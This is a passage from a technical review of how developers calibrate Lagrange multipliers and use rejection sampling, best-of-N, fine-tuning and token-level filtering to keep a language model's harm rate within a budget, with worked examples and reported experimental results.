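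If a sample contains no harmful outputs, a solver that must make the harm rate equal 0.1% fails, because there is nothing harmful to give weight to. A solver that only has to keep the harm rate within a budget returns λ = 0 without warning. A model with a 1% harm rate produces 100 harmless outputs in a row 37% of the time, and a developer who drew only those 100 would leave the model unchanged. A result of λ = 0 should therefore always be reported with the number of harmful outputs in the sample.

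With several requirements, each sampled output is a point with one coordinate per score, and the point whose coordinates are the targets must lie inside the smallest convex region that contains all the sampled points. Smith and colleagues give this as a condition to check before solving. They add a second condition, that no score is a fixed combination of the others across the sample. For example, if two harm classifiers give every sampled output the same score, only the sum of their multipliers matters, and there is no unique way to divide that sum between them.

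In practice, the convex region can easily exclude the targets. Smith's group ran a simulation in which each coordinate of a sample was positive half the time, and they wanted to raise this to 80% for every coordinate. They estimated the multipliers from 100,000 samples. This worked well with fewer than 10 coordinates, but with more than 30 the empirical problem usually had no solution. Reaching the target requires some samples with at least 80% of their coordinates positive, and these quickly become rare as coordinates are added. With 50 coordinates, only about one sample in 84,000 qualifies, so 100,000 samples contain roughly one, and no weighting of a single sample can make each coordinate positive 80% of the time.

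The same thing happened when they wanted protein-design models to match the mix of structures found in nature. With 2,500 samples, they had to cut the number of targets from 99 to 15 before the problem had a solution. Their other method, which penalises missed targets during training and needs no multipliers, handled 1,000 requirements in the simulation but moved the model further from the original than necessary.

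Harm budgets are much easier to satisfy than targets of this kind, because they only require each average to be low enough. If every budget is above zero, a single sampled output that scores zero on every harm guarantees finite multipliers, even with thirty budgets. The difficulty returns when a developer also asks for exact proportions, such as a balance of viewpoints on many topics.

### Many prompts

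For a budget on average harm over all prompts, Huang and colleagues derive the dual function in closed form. In the notation used here, with helpfulness reward r and KL weight β, it is

D(λ) = β E_x[ ln E_p[ exp( (r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β ) ] ] + λε

where E_x averages over prompts and E_p over the reference model's outputs to each prompt. With r = 0 and β = 1, this is the one-prompt function averaged over prompts. The slope is again the budget minus the expected harm under the tilt, now averaged over prompts. The curvature is the average over prompts of the variance of c within each prompt, divided by β. Differences between prompts don't contribute to it. If a judge scored the topic of the question and ignored the answer, the curvature would be zero and no λ would change the average.

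The logarithm has to be inside the average over prompts because each prompt has its own Z(x). Combining the outputs to all prompts into one sample and using the one-prompt method makes λ too small, because it amounts to assuming that the model can make dangerous prompts less common. In the earlier example, 1% of prompts get a harmful answer half the time and the pooled budget is 0.1%. The combined sample gives λ ≈ 1.61 instead of 2.20, and the resulting harm rate is 0.17%.

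Huang's group estimated the slope by drawing several responses to each prompt, computing a softmax-weighted average of the safety scores within each prompt, and averaging the results over prompts. They used 1,000 prompts with 128 responses each from Alpaca-7b-reproduced, a seven-billion-parameter model, and computed λ for eight safety margins from this one dataset. When they trained models with those values, the measured safety improvements were close to the predicted ones. This is good evidence that the estimate works for an ordinary graded safety score, although the experiment didn't test rare harms.

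The number of responses per prompt matters more than the number of prompts. In the experiment, λ settled at about 600 prompts, but with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt it came out too large, especially for strict margins. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every prompt has a harm rate of one half and we draw two responses to each. For a quarter of the prompts both responses are harmful, and reweighting them cannot reduce the harm. The estimated harm rate therefore cannot fall below 25%, whereas the true tilt at λ = 2.3 would have a rate of about 9%, so the search raises λ. This error is on the side of caution, but it changes the model more than the budget requires.

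Chittepu and colleagues minimise the same kind of one-dimensional function to set λ for their best-of-N method. Methods that alternate between adjusting the model and adjusting λ need a rule for changing λ. The standard rule, described in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), changes λ in proportion to the expected harm minus the budget and sets any negative λ to zero. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives such an alternating procedure from the tilt, using −λc as the training reward. The expected harm minus the budget is the negative of the slope of the dual function D, so each adjustment is a downhill step on D as long as the model matches the tilted distribution for the current λ. If it doesn't, the step uses the harm of the wrong distribution and λ can overshoot.

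Adjusting λ during training has the advantage of measuring the harm of the model that the developer will release, including the effect of any failure to match the tilt. Reweighted samples from the reference model estimate only the harm of the exact tilt. A reasonable compromise is to compute λ in advance, train once, and measure the trained model's harm on fresh outputs.

### One multiplier for all prompts, or one for each

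A single λ keeps expected harm within budget on average over traffic. A developer may instead want the expected harm to be at most ε for every prompt. Each prompt then has its own dual function and its own multiplier λ(x), which is zero if the reference model is already within budget on that prompt.

Take two equally common prompts with harm rates of 10% and 0.1%, and a budget of 1%.

| | Reference | One multiplier | One per prompt |
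|---|---|---|---|
| λ for the two prompts | 0, 0 | 1.70, 1.70 | 2.40, 0 |
| Harm rate, riskier prompt | 10% | 1.98% | 1% |
| Harm rate, safer prompt | 0.1% | 0.018% | 0.1% |
| Average harm rate | 5.05% | 1% | 0.55% |
| Average KL(q‖p), in nats | 0 | 0.026 | 0.036 |

The single multiplier leaves the riskier prompt at nearly twice the budget and makes the safer prompt even safer, which a per-prompt budget doesn't require. Separate multipliers bring the riskier prompt down to 1% and leave the safer one unchanged. Most of their extra divergence comes from reaching a lower average, since a single multiplier strong enough to reach an average of 0.55% would produce a divergence of 0.035 nats.

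A single multiplier cannot enforce some requirements, such as gender balance within each profession. Suppose a model's stories about lawyers are mostly about men and its stories about nurses are mostly about women, so that the two imbalances cancel when the stories are pooled. The pooled multiplier is then zero, and the model doesn't change. Smith and colleagues therefore set a separate target for each profession when they adjusted Gemma-2-9B-IT, which had made the lawyer a woman in only 18% of its stories about lawyers.

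A pooled λ can be computed once and applied to any prompt, but separate multipliers require drawing and scoring many outputs for each new prompt to estimate λ(x). If all of those outputs happen to be harmful, λ(x) has no finite value. Smith's group trained one model on all its chosen professions together, hoping the correction would carry over to others. Of six professions left out of training, four became significantly more balanced and two became less balanced. Meeting a per-prompt budget on the calibration prompts therefore doesn't guarantee meeting it on new ones.

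## Sampling from the tilted distribution or retraining the model to match it

Once we know λ, we can compare the tilted probabilities of any two outputs, because the unknown Z cancels in their ratio. Sampling from the tilted distribution is harder, because a language model writes one token at a time and the tilt is defined for whole outputs.

### Why the formula doesn't produce text

Writing from the tilt token by token would require its next-token probabilities. For a partial text u, let V(u) be the average of exp(−λc(y)) over all the ways in which the reference model might finish it. The tilt begins an output with u with probability p(u)V(u)/Z, so the probability that token t comes next is

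q(t|u) = p(t|u) × V(ut) / V(u)

where ut is u with t added. Suppose a model begins half its answers with "Pour" and half with "Mix", and that half of the "Mix" answers turn out harmful but none of the "Pour" answers do. With λ = 2.31, V is 1 after "Pour" and 0.55 after "Mix", so the tilt begins with "Mix" only 35% of the time. It steers away from harm before any harmful word appears, which a filter on single tokens doesn't do.

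Computing V exactly means summing over every possible continuation. Estimating it from 100 sampled continuations per candidate token would still take 500 million continuations for a single answer, assuming 50,000 candidates at each of 100 positions. Some methods steer each token with a reward and replace V with an approximation that is easier to compute, but Chittepu and colleagues point out that the resulting next-token probabilities don't match the exact ones.

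A developer's remaining options are to draw whole outputs from the reference model and select among them, or to train a new network whose next-token probabilities approximate those of the tilted distribution.

### Rejection sampling

If no harm score is negative, we can sample exactly from the tilted distribution by rejection. We draw an output y from the reference model and keep it with probability exp(−λc(y)). Otherwise we discard it and draw again.

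The proof starts from the chance that a draw is y and we keep it, which is p(y) exp(−λc(y)). Summing this over all outputs gives Z, the chance that we keep a draw. A kept output is therefore y with probability p(y) exp(−λc(y))/Z, which is the tilted distribution. Because we keep each draw with probability Z, the average number of draws per answer is 1/Z.

In the drain example, we keep the sound advice every time, the caustic cleaner 56% of the time, and the toxic mixture 31% of the time. This takes 1.05 draws per answer on average. To cut a 1% harm rate to 0.1%, we keep about a tenth of the harmful outputs and need 1.009 draws per answer on average. The procedure doesn't use Z, so we can apply the same λ to every prompt and redraw until we keep an answer.

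Rejection sampling takes few draws here because most outputs are already harmless. With a yes/no score, Z is at least 1 − r for a prompt with harm rate r, so a prompt that gets a harmful answer half the time needs at most two draws on average, however small the budget. For any score between 0 and 1, Z is also at least exp(−λ). With λ = 2.31, no prompt needs more than about ten draws on average, even if every answer is harmful. The number of draws becomes a problem only when λ is very large and nearly all the answers are harmful, as they might be after someone has tricked the model.

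A deployed system would still need to cap the number of draws. If it gave a stock refusal after three rejections, it would refuse about once in 1.4 million answers in the 1% example. It would refuse 73% of the time on a prompt whose answers are all harmful, which is probably what the developer wants.

If scores can be negative, exp(−λc) can exceed 1, so we subtract the lowest possible score from each one, which leads to more rejections. Adding a helpfulness reward r leads to far more. The acceptance probability becomes exp((r − λc − M)/β), where M is the highest possible value of r − λc. If r − λc is three points below M for most answers, we keep about one in 400 when β = 0.5 and one in ten trillion when β = 0.1.

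A developer can avoid this problem by training for helpfulness first and using rejection sampling only for harm. This works because, as shown earlier, the constrained optimum is the helpfulness-trained model tilted by exp(−λc/β). Any flaws in the helpfulness training remain, but the harm budget then applies to the model the developer actually has.

### Sampling without a known bound

Importance resampling doesn't need a maximum score. It draws N outputs and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(−λc(y)), or to exp((r − λc)/β) if there is a reward. The distribution of the result approaches the tilted distribution as N grows. In the 1% example, two draws bring the harm rate to 0.19% and twenty bring it to 0.105%, whereas rejection reaches exactly 0.1% with barely more than one draw on average. Resampling is therefore worth using only where rejection isn't practical.

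A developer can also draw from another model s that is already closer to the tilt. Ordinary rejection sampling would keep a draw with probability p(y) exp(−λc(y)) / (B s(y)), where B is a constant large enough that this never exceeds 1. For a neural network nobody knows such a B, and a cautious guess might reject almost every draw. Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, propose quasi-rejection sampling, which uses a moderate B and keeps any draw for which the formula exceeds 1. Those outputs then appear less often than they should. The largest resulting error in any event's probability is at most the tilt's total probability for those outputs. A larger B reduces this error but causes more rejections, and a developer can estimate both from samples before choosing B.

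They tried this on a version of GPT-2 that writes biographies. 1.8% of its biographies were about scientists and 0.14% about female scientists, and the target was for all to be about scientists and half about women. Khalifa's group had trained a model for this target, and 69% of its biographies were about scientists and 27% about women. With that model as s, keeping one draw in ten raised these shares to 99.7% and 44.8%, and keeping one in a thousand raised them to 99.8% and 49.5%. The method requires the probabilities that both models assign to each text, so it doesn't work with a service that returns only text.

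Markov chain methods need no bound either. They keep a current output, propose a replacement and accept it with a probability that depends on the tilted weights of the two outputs. If the reference model makes the proposals, that probability is exp(−λ(c_new − c_old)), or 1 if the new output is less harmful. After enough steps the current output follows the tilted distribution, but no test reliably shows how many steps are enough, and successive outputs are often the same. When Eikema and colleagues compared methods at similar efficiency, chains that made small edits to a text produced much worse results than methods that proposed whole new texts. If the harm score has a known minimum, rejection sampling draws from the tilted distribution exactly, without waiting for a chain to converge.

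### Best-of-N

Best-of-N replaces the random choice in importance resampling with the highest-scoring output. If the score is harm alone, λ has no effect, because −c and −5c rank the outputs identically. The developer can then adjust only N, which gives coarse control. With a 1% harm rate, best-of-2 returns a harmful output only when both draws are harmful, or 0.01% of the time. That is a tenth of the 0.1% budget, but no other N comes closer without exceeding it, since N = 1 gives 1%.

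In the drain example, best-of-2 lowers the expected harm to 0.0052, far below the budget of 0.03, at a divergence of 0.072 nats. That is within 0.0001 nats of the smallest divergence that could achieve this harm level. So best-of-2 closely approximates a tilt, but it is the tilt with λ ≈ 4.4 instead of 1.17.

For a single prompt and a yes/no score, choosing at random whether to replace a harmful draw corrects this. In the 1% example, if the first draw is harmful, the sampler replaces it with probability 10/11 and accepts the second draw whether or not it is harmful. This lowers the harm rate to exactly 0.1% and leaves the relative probabilities among harmful outputs and among safe outputs unchanged, so it samples exactly from the tilted distribution using at most two draws.

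When the score includes a helpfulness reward, λ matters again because it sets the weight of harm relative to helpfulness. N plays the role of β, since more draws give the score more influence. When ties are rare, the KL divergence of best-of-N from the reference model is ln N − (N − 1)/N nats, or 2.05 nats for N = 20. This divergence is the same for every prompt, even when the reference model's answers needed no improvement, whereas the tilt changes the distribution of answers to a prompt only to the extent that their scores differ.

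### Calibrating best-of-N: LARA

Chittepu's group tested whether a λ computed for the tilt also works for best-of-N. Their method, Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), sets λ with the dual function and ranks answers by r − λc. They tested Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, both fine-tuned on a set of instructions, with prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset in which people judged helpfulness and harm separately.

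To calibrate λ, Chittepu and colleagues drew 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts. They resampled this calibration set 10,000 times, which took about two minutes, and used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting values of λ. Using a high percentile errs towards caution in case the deployed model receives somewhat different prompts. The chosen λ was about 0.6 for Llama and 2.0 for Qwen.

On test prompts, best-of-20 with the calibrated λ met the budget for both models. Smaller values of λ exceeded the budget, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. The calibrated λ also met the budget on the larger Llama-3.1-8B. The following results are for the smaller Llama model over a range of budgets.

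| Budget | λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none exists | – |

The average cost follows the budget closely, and the cautious choice of λ may partly explain the small margin between them. But the cost model is learned from comparisons between answers, so a budget of −4 doesn't correspond to any particular harm rate. The main Qwen experiment used a budget of +0.8 because Qwen started out with a higher cost.

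The last two rows show a limit of selection. At λ = 17.4, the score depends almost entirely on harm, so the method returns roughly the safest of 20 answers, and the harm of these answers averages about −4.5. Lowering that average further requires more draws or a different model.

A theorem bounds the error in LARA's estimate of λ. The bound is the sum of three terms, divided by the smallest curvature of the dual function. One term shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, another shrinks with the square root of the number of responses per prompt, and the third is small. The term for responses contains the factor exp(4(R + ΛC)/β), where R and C are the largest sizes of the reward and the cost and Λ is the upper end of the search range. Even if (R + ΛC)/β is only 1, the theorem's conditions require at least about 300 responses per prompt, whereas the experiments used 20. The theorem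 therefore establishes how the error shrinks, but only the experiments support using such a small calibration set.

Twenty responses can also suffice for a more direct reason. The calibration averages the cost of each prompt's 20 responses, weighted by exp((r − λc)/β), which is exactly the expected cost of importance resampling with 20 draws. The calibrated λ therefore suits a sampler that draws 20 answers, whether or not 20 draws are enough to approximate the tilt. Best-of-20 behaves much like that sampler when β is small. With fewer draws at deployment, the sampler would have fewer safe answers to choose from, and the model could exceed its budget. Chittepu and colleagues advise drawing at least as many answers as during calibration.

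They then compared methods on 1,024 test prompts, with separate models scoring helpfulness and harm. Among the methods that did not change Llama's weights, best-of-20 with the calibrated λ best balanced helpfulness and safety. With λ = 0 its answers were highly harmful, and with λ = 2 they were less helpful and only marginally safer. The methods that steered each token were safer than the fine-tuned starting model but less helpful. The best of these trained a network to predict the final reward from a partial answer, which comes closer to estimating V than scoring partial answers with a reward model meant for whole ones.

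Safe RLHF had an even better balance, which isn't surprising because a trained model isn't confined to the best of 20 answers from the original. But Safe RLHF took four high-end GPUs to train, whereas LARA needed 40,000 sampled responses and a short search.

### Training a network to match the tilt

A trained network writes each answer once, at the usual speed. Khalifa and colleagues train the network s to match the tilt q by minimising KL(q‖s), which amounts to supervised learning on outputs drawn from q. Instead of sampling from q directly, they sample outputs from a proposal model and weight each by p(y) exp(−λc(y)) divided by the proposal's probability for it. The proposal starts as the original model. Whenever s gets closer to q than the current proposal is, it replaces the proposal, so useful outputs become more common as training goes on.

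They tested this on GPT-2 with 17 strict requirements, such as containing a given word or sounding very positive. After 30,000 steps, compliance was still rising but hadn't reached 100%. Methods that maximized a reward instead often complied better but produced worse text. When the text had to be very positive, one of them produced the same sentence, a thank-you to supporters of journalism, in all 10,000 samples. Two sentences made up 80% of the samples from another method, even though it had a KL penalty. The exact optimum of a reward with a KL penalty is itself a tilted distribution, so this collapse suggests that the penalty was too weak or that training went wrong.

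Targets for proportions also came out short. As mentioned earlier, the share of biographies about women rose from 7% to about 36% instead of 50%. In another run, Khalifa and colleagues set four targets at once:

| Topic | Before | Target | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20% |
| Art | 10% | 40% | 32% |
| Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |

The two reductions came closest, with about 80% of the intended change. That is encouraging, because meeting a harm budget also means reducing a rate, but 80% isn't enough when the budget is small. If training achieved 80% of the reduction from 1% to 0.1%, the harm rate would be 0.28%, nearly three times the budget.

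Smith and colleagues offer two other training objectives. The reward loss estimates the multipliers first and then minimises KL(s‖q), with the trained model in front. This is the same as ordinary training with a reward of −λc and a KL penalty, so existing software can do it. The relax loss skips the multipliers and minimises

( E_s[h] − h* )² + w KL(s‖p)

where h is the statistic, h* its target and w a weight that the developer chooses. A finite batch of samples overstates the squared error, because chance variation adds to it, so the method subtracts an estimate of that excess.

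The exact minimum of the relax loss is also a tilt, but it falls short of the target. For a harm score c with target ε, setting the derivative to zero gives λ = 2(E_s[c] − ε)/w, so the remaining error, E_s[c] − ε, is λw/2. Reducing a 1% harm rate to within 0.01 percentage points of a 0.1% target requires a w of about 0.00009, which gives the KL term very little weight in the loss. Developers therefore have to train with several values of w and compare the results.

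### The children's stories

Smith's group tested both losses on the profession stories mentioned earlier, which the nine-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-9B-IT wrote for children. Only 18% of the lawyers in its stories were women, compared with 41% of US attorneys in 2024. The group scored each story −1 for a male character, 0 for an ambiguous one and 1 for a female one, and aimed for an average of zero within each profession. Prompting the model to choose male and female characters equally often reduced the imbalance, but much of it remained.

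They then trained one small set of additional weights on all the chosen professions together, and repeated each run five times. At the same distance from the original model, the reward loss did slightly but significantly better than Khalifa's method. The relax loss left less than a third of the imbalance that Khalifa's method did, though it moved further from the original. Even the run that moved furthest changed the average log-probability of a token by less than 0.01 nats, and the sample stories read as well as before. This is good evidence that training can correct a common fault in a fairly large model. Harm at 0.1% is harder to correct, and in their simulations both losses corrected rare events less accurately than common ones.

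The correction carried over to four of the six professions that Smith and colleagues left out of training, while the other two became less balanced. Training changes the model's behaviour on new prompts in ways nobody specifies in advance. For a harm budget, rejection with a fixed λ avoids this problem because it scores each new answer, provided the harm score works on the new prompts.

### Adjusting the multiplier during training

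When a method such as Safe RLHF adjusts λ during training, λ and the model's behavior can oscillate. A high λ makes the model overcautious, so λ falls, and the model's expected harm then exceeds the limit again before λ has risen enough to prevent it.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* illustrates this with a game in which one player chooses a number a to raise the product ab and the other chooses b to lower it. The solution is a = b = 0. If both players take small steps at once, they circle the solution and move slowly outwards. With a step size of 0.1, their distance from it doubles about every 140 steps. Averages over many steps can still converge, but a developer releases only the final model. The paper's method predicts the next step on each side and corrects for it. The paper proves that the final iterate then converges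 to the solution if the model can represent any distribution, and to somewhere near it for a real network.

The game overstates the danger because it has no KL penalty. With the penalty, each λ has a single best model, and small steps on λ converge if the model stays close to the best one for the current λ. Changing λ slowly relative to the model should therefore remove much of the oscillation, although training takes longer.

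*Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) adapts the approach to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO draws a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The paper's safety version uses the reward −λc. The derivation is sound, but the algorithm has a flaw when harm is the only thing being scored. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation. Doubling λ doubles both the difference and the standard deviation, so once λ is above zero, its size has little effect on the training signal. Leaving out the division would restore λ's effect.

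Training is also harder when harm is rare. If all the answers in a group are harmless, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. With eight answers per group, this happens in 92% of groups when 1% of answers are harmful, and in more than 99% when 0.1% are. The paper's experiments on language models measure accuracy on maths and trivia questions, so they don't show how well the safety version works.

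### Training a proposal and then rejecting

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2025) prove in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that training alone cannot always reach the target. Their target is truncation, which removes every output that breaks a rule and keeps the others in proportion. Fine-tuning fails because the softmax never gives a token zero probability. The theorem is broader and applies to any model whose time to compute next-token probabilities grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length.

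The proof uses a model that writes a hard puzzle and then a guess at its solution, and a rule that accepts only correct guesses. The truncated model must write only puzzles that have a solution. If it could do so one token at a time, we could use its probabilities to tell quickly whether any given puzzle is solvable. That would contradict P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that for some kinds of puzzle, a solution can be checked quickly but there is no quick way to find out whether one exists.

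This worst-case result doesn't directly cover a tilt with finite λ, which still allows every output. The same construction suggests that exact matching is impossible in that case too, but the mismatch could be far too small to matter. The shortfalls in the GPT-2 experiments are a better reason to expect trained models to miss their targets.

The remedy, which they call GUARD, is to train a model s to approximate the target and then reject any of its outputs that break the rule. Every accepted output obeys the rule. Let g be the truncated target, s′ the distribution of accepted outputs and A the share of outputs accepted. Then

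KL(g‖s) = KL(g‖s′) − ln A

This is the Pythagorean identity again. Neither term on the right can be negative, so training s to be closer to the target limits both the distortion of the final outputs and the number of rejections.

Kim and colleagues wanted 30-token texts containing the word "amazing" from Gemma-2B, which produced them only 0.23% of the time. Training with the method of Khalifa and colleagues raised this to 41.6%, so the average number of draws per accepted text fell from 435 to 2.4. In a second test, GPT-2 had to write very happy endings for stories with sad openings, and training raised acceptance from 0.5% to 30.6%. In both cases the accepted texts were about as varied as those from the exact target. Asking for the word in the prompt also raised acceptance, but it made the texts more alike, and they tended to use "amazing" near the beginning. Prompting worked best for starting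 the training, because it supplied acceptable texts from the first step. A Markov chain with the same proposals converged too slowly to be useful.

The same combination works for an average limit. Suppose training has reduced the harm rate to 0.28% and the budget is 0.1%. Rejection sampling with a new λ of about 1.03, calibrated on the trained model's own outputs, lowers the rate to 0.1%, using an average of 1.002 draws per answer. The result is also closer to the original tilt than the trained model was. By the Pythagorean identity, tilting a model to meet a budget exactly brings it closer, in KL(q‖s), to any distribution q that also meets the budget exactly.

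### Choosing between sampling and training

The choice depends mainly on how many draws sampling wastes and how many answers the developer expects to serve. Kim's group used 800,000 draws to train the "amazing" model, which then saved about 432 draws per text. Counting draws alone, the training had saved as many as it used after about 1,850 texts. Rejection in the 1% harm example wastes only 0.009 draws per answer, so saving 800,000 draws would take 88 million answers. With best-of-20, which wastes 19 draws per answer, it would take about 42,000 answers.

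Sampling is therefore the better choice for an ordinary harm budget on a model that is already mostly harmless. It is also better when the budget changes often, since a new λ takes minutes to compute from existing samples, and when the budget must hold exactly, since rejection samples from the tilted distribution without training error. It may be the only choice if the developer has no access to the weights, because rejection, importance resampling and best-of-N all work on text alone.

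Training is better when the sampler accepts few answers, when traffic is heavy enough that the computation saved exceeds the computation spent on training, or when users can't wait. A sampler has to finish and score an answer before showing any of it, whereas a trained model can display each word as it generates it. Drawing several answers in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. Training is also better when the developer wants a large gain in helpfulness, because rejection becomes impractical and best-of-20 performed worse than Safe RLHF. If the developer plans to publish the weights, training is necessary, since anyone who downloads the model can leave out the rejection step.

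A developer who trains the model and controls how it runs should still add rejection sampling after training. If training has brought the model close to the tilted distribution, few answers need a second draw, and the calibration measures the harm rate of the model users will get.

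## The case for a limit on every output

A harm budget above zero permits some harmful answers by design. Peng and colleagues point out that, with a common kind of harm score, a model can meet even a budget of zero while giving harmful answers to a large share of its prompts.

### Safety compensation

Safe RLHF scores safe answers below zero and unsafe ones above it, and the usual budget requires an average score of zero or less. Suppose a model answers two prompts, with scores of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the budget even though its second answer is unsafe. Peng and colleagues call this safety compensation, because the very safe answer makes up for the unsafe one.

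The training objective does not discourage a model from offsetting unsafe answers with very safe ones. In the notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), Safe RLHF maximises the average of r − λ(c − d), where d is the budget. Lowering an answer's cost by one point raises this objective by the same amount whether it makes an unsafe answer safe or a safe answer safer. Once the average cost is below d, λ shrinks, and the model has little incentive to correct its remaining unsafe answers. Peng's group tested this on a model whose average cost was already below zero but whose answers were unsafe nearly half the time. Further training under the average limit made it no safer, while their own method reduced the number of unsafe answers.

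That method, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), replaces the cost c with its positive part, max(c, 0), so every safe answer has a cost of zero. At each step the model answers a batch of prompts, and the cost model sorts the answers into safe and unsafe. RePO trains the model on helpfulness alone for the safe answers and on helpfulness minus λ times cost for the unsafe ones. After each step λ rises in proportion to the batch's average positive cost, up to a cap, and it never falls.

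| | Average cost | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca, for example, has an average cost far below zero, yet more than 9% of its answers are unsafe by the cost model's standard. RePO reduces that share to about 4%. It also raises the average helpfulness reward by 1.01, while Safe RLHF lowers it by 0.71.

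It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from removing compensation. The cost model that scored these answers also guided the training, so the GPT-4 column is better evidence, and the two methods rank the same way there. GPT-4 judged a mostly different set of prompts, which may account for some of the gap between the last two columns. The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca was one its developers had released, so other training details may also differ. RePO reached a lower average cost in both cases, so Safe RLHF might have closed part of its gap with RePO under a stricter budget. Only a comparison at equal average cost would separate the effect of removing compensation from the effect of lowering the average cost.

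### Scores that stop at zero

This kind of compensation requires negative scores. A yes/no flag has none, and neither does a severity grade from 0 to 1 or the positive part of a cost. If a score can't go below zero, its average is zero only when every output the model can produce scores zero, so an average limit with a budget of zero is also a limit on every output. Peng and colleagues rely on this equivalence, proving that their per-output problem has the same solution as one that penalises the average positive cost, with a penalty that can grow without bound. RePO is therefore also an average limit, with a different score and a budget of zero.

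Cutting the score off at zero also stops the tilt from favouring some safe answers over others. Suppose two safe answers score −1 and −11. At λ = 0.3, the tilt multiplies the probability of the second relative to the first by exp(0.3 × 10) ≈ 20. If the second is a flat refusal and the first a useful reply, the model becomes needlessly cautious. With the cutoff, both answers score zero, so the tilt doesn't change their relative probability.

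So a developer who wants an average limit can answer the objection by changing the score, but still has to choose a budget. Taking the positive part makes the two scores in the example 0 and 5. Their average is 2.5, so any budget of 2.5 or more still allows the unsafe answer. The safe answer no longer has a negative score to offset the unsafe one, but its zero still lowers the average. Someone who wants no unsafe answers has to set the budget to zero, so it matters how much more performance is lost with a zero budget than with a small positive one.

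### What it costs to remove every harmful output

Take a yes/no score and a reference model with harm rate p₀. As λ grows, the tilt's factor for harmful outputs goes to zero, Z goes to 1 − p₀, and the tilt becomes truncation, with each safe output's probability divided by 1 − p₀. Write g for the truncated distribution. For any distribution s that never produces a harmful output,

KL(s‖p) = KL(s‖g) − ln(1 − p₀)

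The first term on the right is zero only when s is g, so the truncated distribution g is the closest harmless distribution to the reference model. Its divergence from the reference model is −ln(1 − p₀). For a harm rate of 1%, this is 0.0101 nats, compared with 0.0067 nats for the tilt that meets a budget of 0.1%.

The tilt's divergence is a third smaller, but that is a weak reason to tolerate a little harm, because the whole reduction comes from keeping harmful outputs possible. Both methods leave the safe outputs in their original proportions, so a user who gets a safe answer gets it from the same distribution either way. The two models differ only in the one answer in a thousand that is harmful under the tilt.

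The gap stays small even when the reference model is much worse. In the table, a separate multiplier is chosen for each harm rate to meet a budget of 0.1%. The table also shows the average number of draws per answer in rejection sampling.

| Harm rate before | KL, tilt | KL, truncation | Draws, tilt | Draws, truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0067 | 0.0101 | 1.009 | 1.010 |
| 10% | 0.0997 | 0.1054 | 1.110 | 1.111 |
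| 50% | 0.685 | 0.693 | 1.998 | 2.000 |
| 99% | 4.593 | 4.605 | 99.9 | 100 |

With a single multiplier of λ = 2.31 for all prompts, a prompt with a 99% harm rate needs only about 9 draws instead of 100, because the tilt still lets some harmful answers through. The final answer to such a prompt is harmful 91% of the time.

When a program samples from the tilt by rejection, it scores each output, and if it finds weapon instructions, it still shows them to the user about one time in ten. It is hard to see what the user or the developer gains from this. This argument for a limit on every output assumes that the score reliably recognises weapon instructions. It also assumes that the sampler checks every finished answer, as GUARD does, because training alone leaves some harmful outputs possible.

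### Filtering tokens by their chance of ending safely

A system that rejects whole answers must finish each one before showing any of it. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) applies a limit to each token instead, so the user can read the answer as it is generated.

Their filter uses a value function v, where v(u) is the probability that the reference model would finish the partial text u safely. The program samples a next token t from the reference model and accepts it only if v(ut), the value of the text with t added, is at least a threshold c. (Here c is the threshold, not a harm score.) The tokens that pass keep their original relative probabilities. By the same argument as for whole outputs, this is the smallest change to the next-token distribution, in KL divergence, that excludes every token below the threshold.

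The model in the earlier example begins half its answers with "Pour" and half with "Mix", and half of the "Mix" answers are harmful. The value is 1 after "Pour" and 0.5 after "Mix". Exact truncation would begin with "Mix" a third of the time. A filter with c = 0.6 never allows "Mix", so it loses a third of the model's safe answers. A filter with c = 0.4 doesn't change how often each first word appears, and intervenes only later, when an answer becomes more likely to be harmful. Its divergence is at least 0.35 nats, compared with 0.29 for exact truncation, because it still begins half its answers with "Mix" instead of a third.

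With exact values, any threshold c above zero would be a true limit on every output. A finished text has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't, so the filter would reject every unsafe one. The filter also can't run out of allowed tokens once it has reached a text with a value of at least c. The value of a text is the average of the values one token later, so at least one next token must lead to a value at least as high. The filter can only get stuck on a prompt whose value is already below c.

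Raising c means stepping in earlier, at the risk of disturbing answers that would have ended safely. Einbinder and colleagues prove a bound on this. The share of safe answers in which the value ever dips below c is at most

( c / (1 − c) ) × average of ( p₀(x) / (1 − p₀(x)) )

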